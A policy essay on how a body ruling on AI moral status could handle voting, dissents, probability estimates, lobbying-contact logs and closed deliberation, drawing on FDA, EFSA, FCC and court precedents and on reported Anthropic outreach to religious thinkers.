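FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously since August 2007, at first sometimes by a show of hands and later with electronic buttons. In its guidance, the FDA (2008) explains that early votes might sway later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience. It recommends reading out each member's name and vote shortly afterwards, and considers secret ballots generally inappropriate because the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa (2015) named the method in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*. Members can't see one another's votes while they choose,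 but everyone can see them afterwards.

Two studies compared votes before and after the change. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analyzed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covered 1,091 questions put to a vote at 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016.

| Measure | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
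|---|---|---|
| Unanimous results, Newham and Midjord | 48% | 29% |
| Unanimous results, *Incentivizing Information Exchange* | 45% | 26% |
| The same, after adjusting for differences between meetings | 44.5% | 32.1% |
| Share of questions that speakers addressed to a voting member by name | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn for safety or efficacy reasons | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
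| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety label. The last two rows cover only drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved.

Newham and Midjord explain the fall in unanimity by herding. They estimate that around half of panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that about 9 percent of votes cast in turn were actual herd votes. Even that much herding can make a committee look far more united than it is, and in one of their simulations it raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 percent. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones, which could matter for a classification body that brought in specialists for particular systems.

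*Incentivizing Information Exchange* offers a compatible explanation that puts more weight on the discussion before the vote. Members who must vote without first seeing their colleagues' votes have to ask for their views instead. After the change, discussions covered a wider range of topics, quieter members spoke more, and members asked each other more questions. The paper estimates that broader discussion accounts for just over half of the fall in unanimity.

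The evidence that decisions improved is weaker. All FDA committees switched at the same time, so neither project had a control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest, and the scandal over Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004, had probably made committees warier of risk. In addition, problems had less time to emerge with drugs approved later. After allowing for this, *Incentivizing Information Exchange* still finds a lower rate of new boxed warnings, but no statistically clear change in withdrawals. It also finds that committees did not become stricter. They recommended 72 percent of drugs after the change, up from 67 percent before it.

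These results suggest that members of a classification body should vote simultaneously, even if the body publishes every vote immediately afterwards. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, voting in turn did particularly badly when members had imprecise information, and information about machine consciousness is very imprecise. But simultaneous voting protects members only from one another's influence, because developers and campaigners can still see how each member voted.

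Members can also influence each other before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined non-unanimous votes by an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more often in the minority. This was also true when the panel voted simultaneously, although that result was only just statistically significant. A body could draw lots for the speaking order, or have members write down their views before anyone spoke.

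Officials who dislike public disagreement can also ask for fewer votes. In 2023 the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, told an industry meeting that advisory committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes." The advocacy group Public Citizen worried that committees would vote less often on central questions such as whether to approve a drug. In 2024 Public Citizen and the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI) urged the FDA to keep the votes. To prevent this problem in classification proceedings, a statute could require the classification body to vote in every one.

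### Minority opinions at EFSA and in court

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had to publish its experts' minority opinions even before the 2019 reform, under its founding law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2020 text). There seems to be no published count of how often the experts write one.

In 2010, a European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) panel kept its existing safe daily intake for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. One member argued in a minority opinion that new animal studies made the limit so uncertain that it should only be temporary. EFSA lowered the limit and made it temporary in 2015, then cut it again by a factor of 20,000 in 2023. The minority opinion may not have caused either change, but it showed later readers where the 2010 conclusion was weakest.

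Courts differ on whether judges can dissent publicly. The Court of Justice of the EU issues a single judgment and does not reveal how its judges voted. Its judges serve six-year terms that governments can renew, so secrecy protects a judge who rules against their own government. The European Court of Human Rights publishes dissents, but its judges serve a single nine-year term. A classification body that published votes by name could also limit members to a single term, so that they would not have to worry about reappointment, though they might still hope for a job with a developer afterwards.

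Judges on the US federal courts of appeals have life tenure, but they are still reluctant to dissent from rulings they disagree with. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, by Epstein, Landes and Posner, calls this "dissent aversion." The paper found that judges dissented less often when caseloads were heavier, and more often in courts with more judges and wider ideological differences. It attributes the effect of court size to collegiality, because in a small court the same few people have to keep working together. Colleagues may also resent a dissent because it makes the majority write a longer opinion, and other judges rarely cite dissents.

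A standing panel of seven would be about as small as the smallest of these courts, and frequent reassessments would keep it busy, so its members might not always dissent when they disagreed. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012), in *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?*, argue that when little is at stake ideologically, even a slight reluctance to dissent is likely to produce a unanimous ruling. The panel could therefore vote 7–0 on a minor update to a chatbot even if some members had real doubts.

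The finding that judges rarely cite dissents also counts against the claim that minority opinions help later revision. A classification body could deal with this by requiring every reassessment to begin with an answer to the previous minority opinion.

Dissent may also make a decision easier to ignore. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange*, the FDA follows 97.4 percent of its committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8 percent of those backed only by a majority. Part of the gap is probably because committees agree more often on easy cases. Still, a legislature that disliked a ruling on moral status could quote the minority opinion as a reason to override the ruling, and a developer could quote it when challenging the ruling in court.

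A developer could also use a signed dissent to identify a member to object to before the next case. In 2009 the FDA acknowledged that the drug company Lilly had phoned to question a particular expert's place on the panel reviewing its heart drug prasugrel. A body could publish minority opinions without names, though in a field as small as AI consciousness, readers might recognize the author from the argument.

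### Same evidence, different theories

When drug experts split on a vote, they usually disagree about what the trials show or how much risk is acceptable. Members of a moral-status panel could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether an AI is conscious, because they hold different theories of consciousness.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) ranks five views by the level of detail at which they locate consciousness. Behaviorists look at what a system does, and computational functionalists at the computations behind it. Supporters of integrated information theory look at the physical cause-and-effect structure that carries out the computations. Biological naturalists look for the relevant biology, and "4E" theorists for a body engaged with its surroundings. The paper assumes that any system that meets the condition at one level also meets the conditions at all the coarser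 ones. The probability of meeting a coarser condition is then

P(coarser) = P(finer) + P(coarser, given not finer) × P(not finer).

Suppose a chatbot has a 10 percent chance of meeting a stricter condition for consciousness and, if it fails that one, a 50 percent chance of meeting a looser one. Any system that meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one, so the chatbot's chance of meeting the looser condition is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90, or 55 percent. The second term can't be negative, so a member who holds the stricter theory can't be more confident that the chatbot is conscious than a colleague who holds the looser one, as long as they agree about everything else.

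The ranking shows how far a vote could depend on who appointed the panel, although real members would seldom agree about everything else and many would divide their confidence among several theories. If four functionalists and three biological naturalists voted 4–3 for moral status, replacing one functionalist with a biological naturalist could reverse the result with no change in the evidence. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would reveal this dependence, which a tally alone would hide. It would also help a court judge whether the panel was balanced, a question that stopped the US vaccine committee's work in 2026.

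### Publishing probabilities

A yes-or-no vote also does not show how sure members are. In the three invented panels below, each member votes yes if they think the system is more likely than not to be sentient.

| Panel | Members' probabilities of sentience (%) | Vote | Average | Members at 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46, 47, 48, 51, 52, 53, 55 | 4–3 yes | 50% | 7 |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 51, 52, 54, 55 | 4–3 yes | 32% | 4 |
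| C | 45, 47, 48, 49, 90, 92, 95 | 4–3 no | 67% | 7 |

Panels A and B publish the same tally, but A's members nearly agree, while three of B's members are almost certain that the system feels nothing. Panel C votes no even though its members' average estimate of the chance of sentience is more than twice B's. If the law protected any system with at least a 30 percent chance of sentience, all seven members of panel C would vote for protection. A legislature that saw only the 4–3 vote against sentience could not know this.

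The theory behind each figure also matters, because it affects what evidence should change a member's estimate. Suppose two members both put the chance that a system is conscious at 30 percent, and both think it can't be conscious if functionalism is false. The first is 60 percent confident in functionalism and thinks that, if it is true, there is an even chance that the system is conscious. The second is only 30 percent confident in functionalism but certain that the system is conscious if it is true. If a better test of the system's computations raised the chance of consciousness under functionalism to 90 percent, the first member's estimate would rise to 54 percent. The test would hardly affect the second member, who would need a better argument for functionalism. If members published their theories with their figures, the panel could see which of them had reason to reconsider when a new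 version of the system arrived.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a tool that calculates a probability of consciousness under each of several theoretical stances, while experts rate the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. The tool repeats the calculation with starting probabilities from 10 to 90 percent, and the choice of starting probability can matter a great deal. Evidence that is three times as likely to appear in a conscious system as in a non-conscious one raises a probability of 10 percent to 25 percent, but raises a probability of 90 percent only to 96 percent. Members would therefore need to publish their starting probabilities as well.

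A probability of 52 percent suggests a precision that nobody has on this subject. If the average decided the case, members would also have a reason to exaggerate. In panel B, the member at 55 percent could raise the average by more than six points by claiming to be certain. The body could avoid this by deciding cases by vote and publishing the probabilities only as part of members' reasons.

Publishing probabilities would also give a developer more ways to buy influence. A member who changed a vote from yes to no would have to explain it, but one who lowered an estimate from 40 to 28 percent could simply claim to have reconsidered. If the law protected systems rated at 30 percent or higher, that small change could decide a case. The body could make such changes easier to spot by having members record their estimates before and after discussion, but members who knew that the public would compare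 the two might be less willing to change their minds.

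## Logs of lobbying contacts

A contact log lists ex parte contacts, which are communications with a decision-maker about a case that take place outside the public record. If a member's estimate of the probability that a chatbot is sentient falls from 40 to 28 percent between two meetings, the log would show who phoned the member in between, which the published reasons won't. A log should reduce members' candor less than an open meeting would, because their conversations with one another stay private.

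The Federal Bar Association's *Openness in Government* (1979) notes that the Government in the Sunshine Act both opened agencies' meetings and restricted ex parte contacts. Those restrictions cover only formal proceedings, so courts and agencies have had to work out how to handle such contacts in all other proceedings.

### Eighteen visits from broadcasters, none from the public

In the early 1970s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was deciding which films and sports events pay television could show. It took written comments and heard oral argument in public. When the rules reached a federal appeals court, in *Home Box Office Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the judges ordered the commission to list every private communication it had received about them. The list was more than 60 pages long and included contacts involving nearly every party to the case.

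Many of these contacts took place between the end of oral argument in October 1974 and the decision in March 1975, a period when the record should have been closed. In those five months, broadcasters met commission staff or members about 18 times, cable companies about nine times, and the film and sports industries five times each. The public-interest groups had no meetings.

A brief by Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel who had made private contacts himself, described how word of the commission's tentative decision leaked out after each closed meeting and lobbyists hurried in to change it.

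Outside the public sessions, broadcasters had privately told staff what kind of regulation they "could live with." The court said that if the commission had relied on such talks, the public debate was a sham. It also objected that nobody had been able to respond to the lobbyists' claims, so errors in them could go uncorrected.

The judges could not tell whether the lobbying had changed the rules, because the commission's list of contacts was vague and didn't show what people had said. The court sent the case back for a hearing to find out. If a moral-status body logged only names and dates, its critics would also be unable to tell whether lobbying had changed its decisions.

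### Ban, disclose or publish later

The court's 1977 ruling came close to banning lobbying contacts after an agency formally proposed a rule. Officials involved in the decision were supposed to refuse to discuss it with interested parties. If a contact happened anyway, the agency had to put the document, or a summary of the conversation, in the public file immediately. Before the proposal, officials could talk to anyone, and the agency had to disclose only the information on which it based its action.

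The US Environmental Protection Agency circulated a memo in which its general counsel warned that the ruling raised serious questions about unpublicized contacts after a proposal. But the same appeals court narrowed the ruling within months, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop adding procedures that Congress had not required.

Cato's *regulatory oversight wins court* recounts that after the comment period closed on the EPA's 1979 limits on pollution from coal-fired power plants, agency officials met interest groups, Senate majority leader Robert Byrd and President Jimmy Carter. Environmental groups sued. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld the standards and found that the Clean Air Act did not forbid such meetings. The court required the agency to put on file anything of central relevance to the rule, but not a record of every conversation with the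 president. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) wrote that the ruling on these contacts might matter even more than the decision on the pollution standards.

The two cases support different rules partly because the agencies were making different kinds of decisions. The FCC was dividing a valuable market among rival companies, while EPA was setting a national standard. A moral-status body would make both kinds. A ruling on one developer's chatbot would resemble the FCC's decision, and that favors a ban, while a revision of the criteria for every system would be more like EPA's.

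In Recommendation 2014-4, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised agencies not to ban private contacts in ordinary rulemaking, because people may explain complex or sensitive matters better in conversation. ACUS said that once an agency has proposed a rule, the agency should publish the substance of any contact about it. If important new information arrives after comments close, ACUS said, the agency should consider reopening the comment period.

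The FCC already has a roughly similar system. Anyone who lobbies it in person on a pending rule must file a notice within two business days, under rules the commission revised in March 1997 (FCC, 1997) and tightened in 2011. The notice must list everyone who took part and either summarize the arguments or cite the page of an earlier filing that contains them. The commission bans most contact for about a week before a public vote. Stricter rules apply when it is judging a dispute between particular parties.

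Since January 2025, EU commissioners, their advisers and all the European Commission's managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The requirement now covers about 1,500 people, up from about 400. They may meet only lobbyists listed in the EU's Transparency Register, and they must publish minutes. The register shows who a lobbyist works for and roughly how much that organization spends on lobbying, but not what the organization asked for on a given day.

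Under Ireland's Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015, lobbyists file a return three times a year that lists the officials they approached, the subject, the method and the result they wanted. An Irish entry is more useful than most because readers can compare the result the lobbyist wanted with the decision. But companies that lobby for themselves are generally covered only if they have more than ten full-time employees, so a small AI developer could lobby without registering.

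Suppose a developer's lobbyist speaks to a member by prearranged video call on Tuesday, January 5, 2027. The table shows when the public would learn of the call under each kind of rule.

| Rule | What happens | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, as in the 1977 ruling | The member should refuse the call; if it takes place, a summary goes on file | At once |
| Disclosure by the lobbyist, as at the FCC | The lobbyist files a summary of the arguments | January 7 |
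| Publication by the official, as at the European Commission | The official publishes the meeting within two weeks | January 19 |
| Periodic returns, as in Ireland | The lobbyist files after the four-month period ends | May 21 |

If the body voted in March, the call would become public under the Irish rule at least seven weeks after the vote, too late for anyone to respond to it. Periodic publication can still help researchers find patterns across many cases. The White House office that reviews draft US regulations publishes records of its meetings with outsiders. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, analyzed 1,080 of these meetings from 2001 to 2011. Industry accounted for 65 percent of outside participants' appearances and public-interest groups for 12 percent.

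A ban on lobbying contacts would face a different problem in AI cases. The 1977 ruling let people talk freely before a proposal, but developers replace their models within months, so another case would always be approaching. A company could lobby for its new chatbot while the old one was under review and truthfully say that no case on the new one was open. The body would therefore need to log contacts about any system it could foresee classifying. The ban could then apply to members from the first filing to the decision. Technical staff, who have to ask the developer how its model works, could keep talking to the company under a two-day disclosure rule.

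### Missing entries and coffee across the street

The reliability of lobbying logs depends heavily on what people choose to write in them. In 2015, when the EU's lobbying register was still voluntary, Transparency International's EU office filed complaints that more than 4,000 entries, over half of the total, were inaccurate, incomplete or implausible. Some errors were probably careless, and the group was itself campaigning for a mandatory register.

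The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks a random sample of federal lobbyists' quarterly reports every year. It finds that most lobbyists file on time and can document their figures. In several recent years, though, about a fifth or more of reports did not properly disclose a lobbyist's past work in certain government jobs. For a moral-status body, the equivalent would be omitting that a lobbyist used to work there. Lobbyists are also required to name only the agency they contacted, not the official.

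British government departments publish records of ministers' meetings only quarterly, often with descriptions that contain almost no information. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, called for monthly publication and fuller descriptions.

Prompt disclosure can also favor insiders if they know when to lobby. GAO found in 2007 that some companies and trade groups learned before the public did which FCC rules were coming up for a vote. They could make their case before the ban on late contacts began, while other groups found out only after it had. A classification body could avoid this by announcing its voting dates to everyone at once.

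There is some evidence that people move their conversations to places a log doesn't cover. In June 2010 Eric Lichtblau reported in *The New York Times* that White House officials were meeting lobbyists at a coffee shop across the street, where the meetings would not appear in the visitor log. Lobbyists said this had happened hundreds of times. Chile requires officials to log meetings with lobbyists, but in early 2024 Chilean media reported that several ministers had met business leaders at a private home without logging it.

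Messages are easy to leave out of lobbying logs. In 2020 the former British prime minister David Cameron sent ministers and officials dozens of messages on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company that employed him. The UK's register of lobbyists did not cover the messages because Cameron was an employee and not a consultant. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the EU's rules also did not cover unplanned meetings, phone calls and emails. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not credibly explained why it could not produce text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer.

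These cases show that evasion happens, but not how common it is. Nobody counted conversations before and after a log began, and some of the people who met over coffee may not have been trying to avoid the log. A rule that covers any substantive communication, wherever it takes place, at least removes location as an excuse for not logging a conversation.

### What a usable entry contains

An entry should let an outsider work out what someone wanted and check whether the body did it. The example below is invented.

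| Field | Entry that tells readers little | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| People | Company representatives | Two named employees of the developer, the member and one named aide |
| Employer and funder | The developer | The developer, plus the law firm it paid to arrange the call |
| Date | First quarter | March 9, 2:00 to 2:40 p.m. |
| Channel | Meeting | Video call, at the developer's request |
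| Case | AI policy | Reassessment of the developer's chatbot, version 4 |
| Request made | General discussion | To give no weight to the test in which the chatbot gave up rewards, and to delay the vote until version 5 |
| Documents handed over | None listed | Nine slides, now in the docket with two passages blacked out |

The most important detail in a log entry is what the lobbyist asked for. If a developer calls a member to ask for a delayed vote and the body then delays it, readers can ask why, and if the vote isn't delayed, the entry is evidence that the request failed. The entry should also record the member's reply, since a promise to a developer would be more serious than a request from one.

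Both sides should file. EFSA learns about studies from the company and the laboratory separately, and a body could compare two accounts of a phone call in much the same way. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of what both have left out. Suppose that over a year a member logs 40 contacts with a developer, the developer logs 36, and 30 appear in both lists. Together they have disclosed 46. The developer recorded 30 of the member's 40 contacts, or 75 percent. If it recorded the same share of all contacts, the true total would be

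36 / 0.75 = 48,

so about two contacts are missing from both lists. The method assumes that the two sides forget things independently. It fails if they agree to hide a conversation, and they have most reason to do that when the conversation matters. Random audits of phone and calendar records would be a better check on deliberate concealment.

### Dinners, grants and old friends

Even a well-designed form would leave members unsure about some contacts, and a moral-status body would meet several awkward ones early on.

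One evening in April 2026, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside Rabbi Mois Navon at dinner in an expensive San Francisco restaurant, after a day of meetings between the company and religious thinkers. Earlier that day, Olah had argued that AI models could display expressions resembling feelings. At dinner, Navon noticed the hosts talking about the company's model, Claude, "like a conscious being," according to an article by Elizabeth Dias in *The New York Times*, which also appeared in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Hale (2026) reports in *NYT* that guests went home with a thank-you note, a mug and a bound copy of the document that sets out Claude's values.

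None of those guests was ruling on anything, but if a member of a classification body had been at the table, a log of formal meetings would have covered the day and missed the most revealing conversation. Members should log any talk about a pending or likely case, along with the host, who paid and any gifts. One entry could cover the whole table, and members shouldn't have to log everyone who happens to be in the same restaurant.

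A shared research grant could generate hundreds of contacts. Suppose a member and a developer's scientist both work on a five-year project about animal consciousness. If the member logged every email about mouse experiments, readers would struggle to find the one that mentioned the chatbot. The member could instead make a standing entry for the grant, listing the funder, amount, collaborators and dates, and add a separate entry whenever the case came up. If the developer funded the grant, logging would not be enough, and the member should probably stay out of the case.

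Friendly messages are harder to police because the sender and recipient may not think of them as lobbying. A former colleague who now works for the developer might text a member, "Hope you're not taking that rewards test seriously." Even if the text is unofficial and the company doesn't know about it, the sender is asking the member to discount evidence. The log should therefore cover personal phones and include any message about the case, whatever its tone. The member could forward the text to the staff and reply that the sender is welcome to file a comment.

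When an academic funded by the developer lobbies, the log might show only a name and a university. Readers need to know about the funding even if the academic sincerely holds the view and held it long before the money arrived. The funder field should therefore cover grants, consulting fees, shares and free computing from any developer over, say, the past three years. A campaign group's funding should go in the same field. Asking only about the developer under review would miss funding from a rival that wanted the chatbot restricted.

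The system under review might also write to a member itself. As with docket comments, a user or the developer might be behind the message, but an AI agent with an email account could also send one while doing another task. The log entry should give the model version, the account and who started the agent, or state that these could not be established. The docket should include the message and as much of the instructions behind it as the body can obtain, because without them readers could not tell whether the system was making its own plea or taking part in a marketing campaign.

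The volume of messages would be a problem here, as it is with docket comments. Naaman and Pasquale warn that bots can also overwhelm constituents' letters to their representatives. If 10,000 similar messages arrived, staff could log them as one batch, with a count and a sample.

Members could also start such a conversation without realizing it. A member who used the chatbot under review to summarize the docket would be taking advice about the case from its subject, and the developer might be able to read the exchange. The simplest rule would be for members to use a different company's system for office work and to question the one under review only in recorded sessions. A rival's system might also be biased, so the body would need to disclose which system it used.

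### When the lobbying happens at the Vatican

A body that logs all its own contacts could still miss lobbying of the people who influence it. Dias reported on September 29, 2026, that Olah began approaching religious thinkers in the fall of 2025. Private meetings and calls followed, and many participants signed nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research. Dias interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who took part. Many had been skeptical that AI models might have feelings, and many left ready to take the question seriously. Anthropic described the project as an effort to make AI a positive force in the world, though some participants thought the company also seemed very concerned with protecting Claude.

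The Vatican invited Anthropic to speak at the May 25 launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Anthropic cofounder Olah read an advance copy, which denied that AI systems have experiences, and proposed pulling out. According to the *Times*, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*, Olah and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers in Rome to "take the prospect of A.I. model consciousness seriously." Hale attributes this account to two participants.

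Later accounts sometimes go further. Naaman and Pasquale write that Anthropic reportedly lobbied the Vatican to reverse its position, and Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Has Been Aggressively Lobbying the Vatican to Consider AI Consciousness*, calls the effort aggressive. Asking a pope to change a text is a bigger request than asking advisers to take a possibility seriously. The encyclical kept its position. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is in The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), which cites the *Times* as reporting that Olah supported the event despite disagreeing with the pope, and felt a responsibility to voice concerns.

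No classification body existed, so Anthropic had no contact to report, and a company is free to make its case to a church. But if a body later opened a case on Claude and received submissions from bishops, rabbis and theologians, its log would list the submissions and not the dinners or briefings that came before them. Readers might assume that a dozen religious figures were independent of the developer when several had heard its case in private. The same could happen with submissions from patients' groups, unions or legislators. In the pay-television case, Geller's brief said that the broadcaster ABC had gone to "key members of Congress," who then successfully pressed the FCC not to relax its rules. A log of the FCC's own visitors would have shown its contacts with Congress but not ABC's earlier contacts with those members.

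The body could ask everyone who files a submission to list any money, hospitality or private briefings they have received from a developer on the subject. Some people would volunteer this anyway. A participant writing for AI and Faith, for example, has described sitting in a boardroom at Anthropic's headquarters on March 30 and 31, 2026, with 14 other Christian scholars. The body could also require a developer with a case before it to list the outside groups the developer has briefed about the system's moral status.

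Such a duty would have limits. A US or EU body could not make the Vatican publish a list of its visitors, and a rule that made churches report their conversations would invite a lawsuit over religious freedom. Binding the developer would be easier. The body could refuse to consider a developer's evidence until the company released outside experts from any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from telling the body what they had seen.

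## Closed deliberation as protection from pressure

A classification body could log every contact with outsiders and still let its members talk to one another in private. The main argument for that privacy so far has been that it lets members speak candidly. Public bodies also withhold information to keep their members safe, protect companies' trade secrets, and avoid helping someone do harm. Officials often cite several of these reasons at once, although each justifies a different kind of secrecy.

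### What each reason would keep secret

The only strong reason to close a whole session is to let members speak candidly. Deleting names from a transcript would do little for a member who is afraid to voice a doubt, because colleagues and lobbyists could often guess who was speaking on a panel of seven. But this reason applies only when members are arguing among themselves, because when they question a developer, the party with the most at stake is already in the room.

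Threats to members call for a narrower measure than closing deliberations. A campaigner can watch a debate without learning where anyone lives, so the body could keep addresses and phone numbers out of its files and, if a threat was serious, members' names as well. Trade secrets and dangerous technical details usually appear only in certain passages of certain documents. The body could black out those passages and close the meeting only while members discussed them.

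| Reason | Close the meeting? | Withhold from documents | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candor | Yes, while members deliberate | Drafts, and notes of who argued what | The decision, or a fixed time after it |
| Members' safety | No, unless someone threatens the meeting itself | Contact details and, at most, names | The threat passes |
| Trade secrets | Only while members discuss the secret | The secret passage | The secret loses its value |
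| Hazardous information | Only while members discuss the hazard | The dangerous detail, but not the conclusion | The detail is widely known |

### What US and EU law protects

In the United States, the deliberative-process privilege lets agencies withhold advice that officials received before making a decision. Agencies usually invoke it through Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. They must show that a record is predecisional (written before the agency decided) and deliberative (part of the discussion about what to decide). A staff memo urging an agency to distrust a chatbot's statements about itself would probably qualify, but the chatbot's test results would not, because agencies must release facts that they can separate from the advice.

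A memo also loses the privilege if the agency adopts it as the explanation for a decision, as the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975). In a 2001 case about the Klamath River, the Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to papers in which Native American tribes had argued for their own share of scarce water. A developer's letter arguing for a low category should therefore fall outside the exemption too.

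Congress added two more limits in 2016. Agencies can no longer use the privilege to withhold records that are 25 or more years old, and they can withhold newer ones only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that an agency must explain how releasing the particular records would do harm, and that a general prediction that officials would become less frank is not enough. A judge who doubts the explanation can read the records in private, as one in Florida decided to do with some of the papers in *The Foundation for Government Accountability v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2023).

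US law protects frank advice better on paper than in a meeting. An agency covered by the Government in the Sunshine Act can keep a member's memo secret but can't close a meeting just so the member can say the same thing aloud. That may be one reason some members turned to memos after the Act passed. Advisory committees have even less protection. In 1988 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act generally doesn't cover a committee's own papers, because the committee is not an agency.

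Under Article 4(3) of the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, an institution that has not yet made a decision must refuse access to an internal document on the matter if releasing it would seriously undermine its decision-making. After the decision, the same test applies only to documents containing opinions for internal use. In both cases the institution must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, whereas Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such override.

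The override is hard to use because EU courts usually want a more specific reason than the general value of transparency. But they also expect institutions to justify their secrecy. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that the European Commission could not simply presume that its studies of a planned law's effects should stay secret until it had proposed the law. A classification body in the EU would probably have to justify its secrecy case by case, which would be harder once it had ruled.

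### Who wrote which comment

EFSA tried two of these defenses in a dispute over a guidance document on how pesticide companies should include published, peer-reviewed research in their applications, as EU law requires. Outside experts commented on a draft. In November 2010 two campaign groups, ClientEarth and Pesticide Action Network Europe, asked for the working versions and the experts' comments.

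EFSA first refused to release the experts' comments under Article 4(3), to protect its decision-making. It adopted the guidance in February 2011 and released the comments that December, but withheld the experts' names, this time as personal data. The groups already had the experts' names, biographies and declarations of interest, but they wanted to know who had made which comment.

A lower court sided with EFSA in 2013, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision in *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015). It agreed that information linking an expert's name to a comment is personal data, even when the expert comments in a professional capacity. The law then in force allowed EFSA to release such data if the requester showed that release was necessary and EFSA had no reason to think it would harm the expert's legitimate interests. If EFSA did have such a reason, it had to weigh the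 expert's interests against the requester's.

The groups' general appeal to transparency failed this test, but they succeeded with a more specific argument, based on a study that found links between industry lobbies and most members of an EFSA working group. The court accepted that outsiders needed the names to see how each expert might have influenced a document that affected companies' business. It rejected EFSA's warning about harm to the experts because EFSA gave no grounds specific to the case. The court added that disclosure might help the experts by dispelling suspicions or giving them a chance to answer.

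EFSA sent the groups the names on October 28, 2015, almost five years after the request. It still withheld the names of its own staff and of the member states' representatives, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA hands over names attached to expert comments* (2015). EFSA said the ruling could inhibit scientists' discussions, and its director, Bernhard Url, argued that science needs "a protected room" where experts can challenge each other freely.

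The ruling leaves room for closed deliberation, since it concerned written comments on guidance that EFSA had already adopted. A moral-status body under similar rules could deliberate in private, but might later have to reveal who had argued for what if critics could document members' ties to developers. Critics without a study like the one in the EFSA case would have a weaker claim to disclosure, even if their suspicions were correct.

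### Initials at the University of Washington

Another dispute over names involved a body more like one that would judge AI moral status. US universities that use live animals in federally funded research must have a committee that approves, changes or rejects the experiments. The University of Washington's committee has 34 to 40 members and alternates, all unpaid. The public could attend its monthly meetings or watch them online, but all members except the chair, Jane Sullivan, and the lead veterinarian appeared only under their initials.

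In 2021 the animal-rights group PETA asked for records that would identify members. Sullivan and an anonymous colleague sued to stop the university from releasing the names, and other members later brought a second case.

| Date | Court | Members' main argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | District court | Freedom of association | Court blocks release |
| February 2023 | Ninth Circuit appeals court | The same | Reversal: the freedom doesn't cover official duties |
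| May 2023 | District court | Privacy and personal security | Court blocks release again |
| December 2023 | Ninth Circuit | The same | First case ends: the two plaintiffs had no standing to sue |
| 2024 | District court, second case | Privacy | Court blocks release |
| December 2024 | Ninth Circuit | The same | Reversal: names and committee seats are not highly sensitive |
| April 10, 2025 | District court | State records law and federal policy | Court refuses to block release |

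The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2024) contrasted a seat on a government committee with medical or sexual history, which the constitutional right to privacy can protect. The memorandum is not binding precedent, so another court could decide the issue differently.

The last ruling in the table, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order re: Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), examined what happened after an earlier release. In March 2021 the university gave PETA the names and email addresses of nearly all the committee's members. It appointed about 20 people to the committee over the next four years, and almost all the members whose details it had released were still serving. The court concluded that the committee could still recruit and do its work.

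At one meeting, an activist suggested using Sullivan's cats in experiments. The committee canceled its December 2024 meeting after receiving a message its leaders found menacing, but the sender had used a publicly listed address, so hiding members' names would not have prevented the message. The members also cited the harassment of three prominent animal researchers. The court gave that harassment little weight because the researchers had promoted their work publicly and none sat on the committee.

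This evidence is weaker than the order suggests. The new members joined while the university was still using initials, so they may have expected to stay anonymous. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If the committee stayed the same size and kept its 20 recruits, at most about 20 of the earlier members could have remained. And the court could not count people who declined to join, or doubts that members kept to themselves.

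The members asked the court to dismiss their lawsuit that spring. In August 2025 the state attorney general's office told PETA that the committee would start using members' full names, according to an article on PETA's website, *Victory! University of Washington Animal Oversight Committee to Reveal Members' Full Names* (Waldman, 2025).

The names allowed PETA to check who sat on the committee. Federal rules require such committees to include a non-scientist and someone with no ties to the institution. PETA's *UW Ran Corrupt Animal Experiment Oversight Committee While Receiving Millions* (2025) alleges that the university filled these seats with people who included supporters of animal research, a former employee, and a donor married to a former employee. PETA asked the federal government to investigate.

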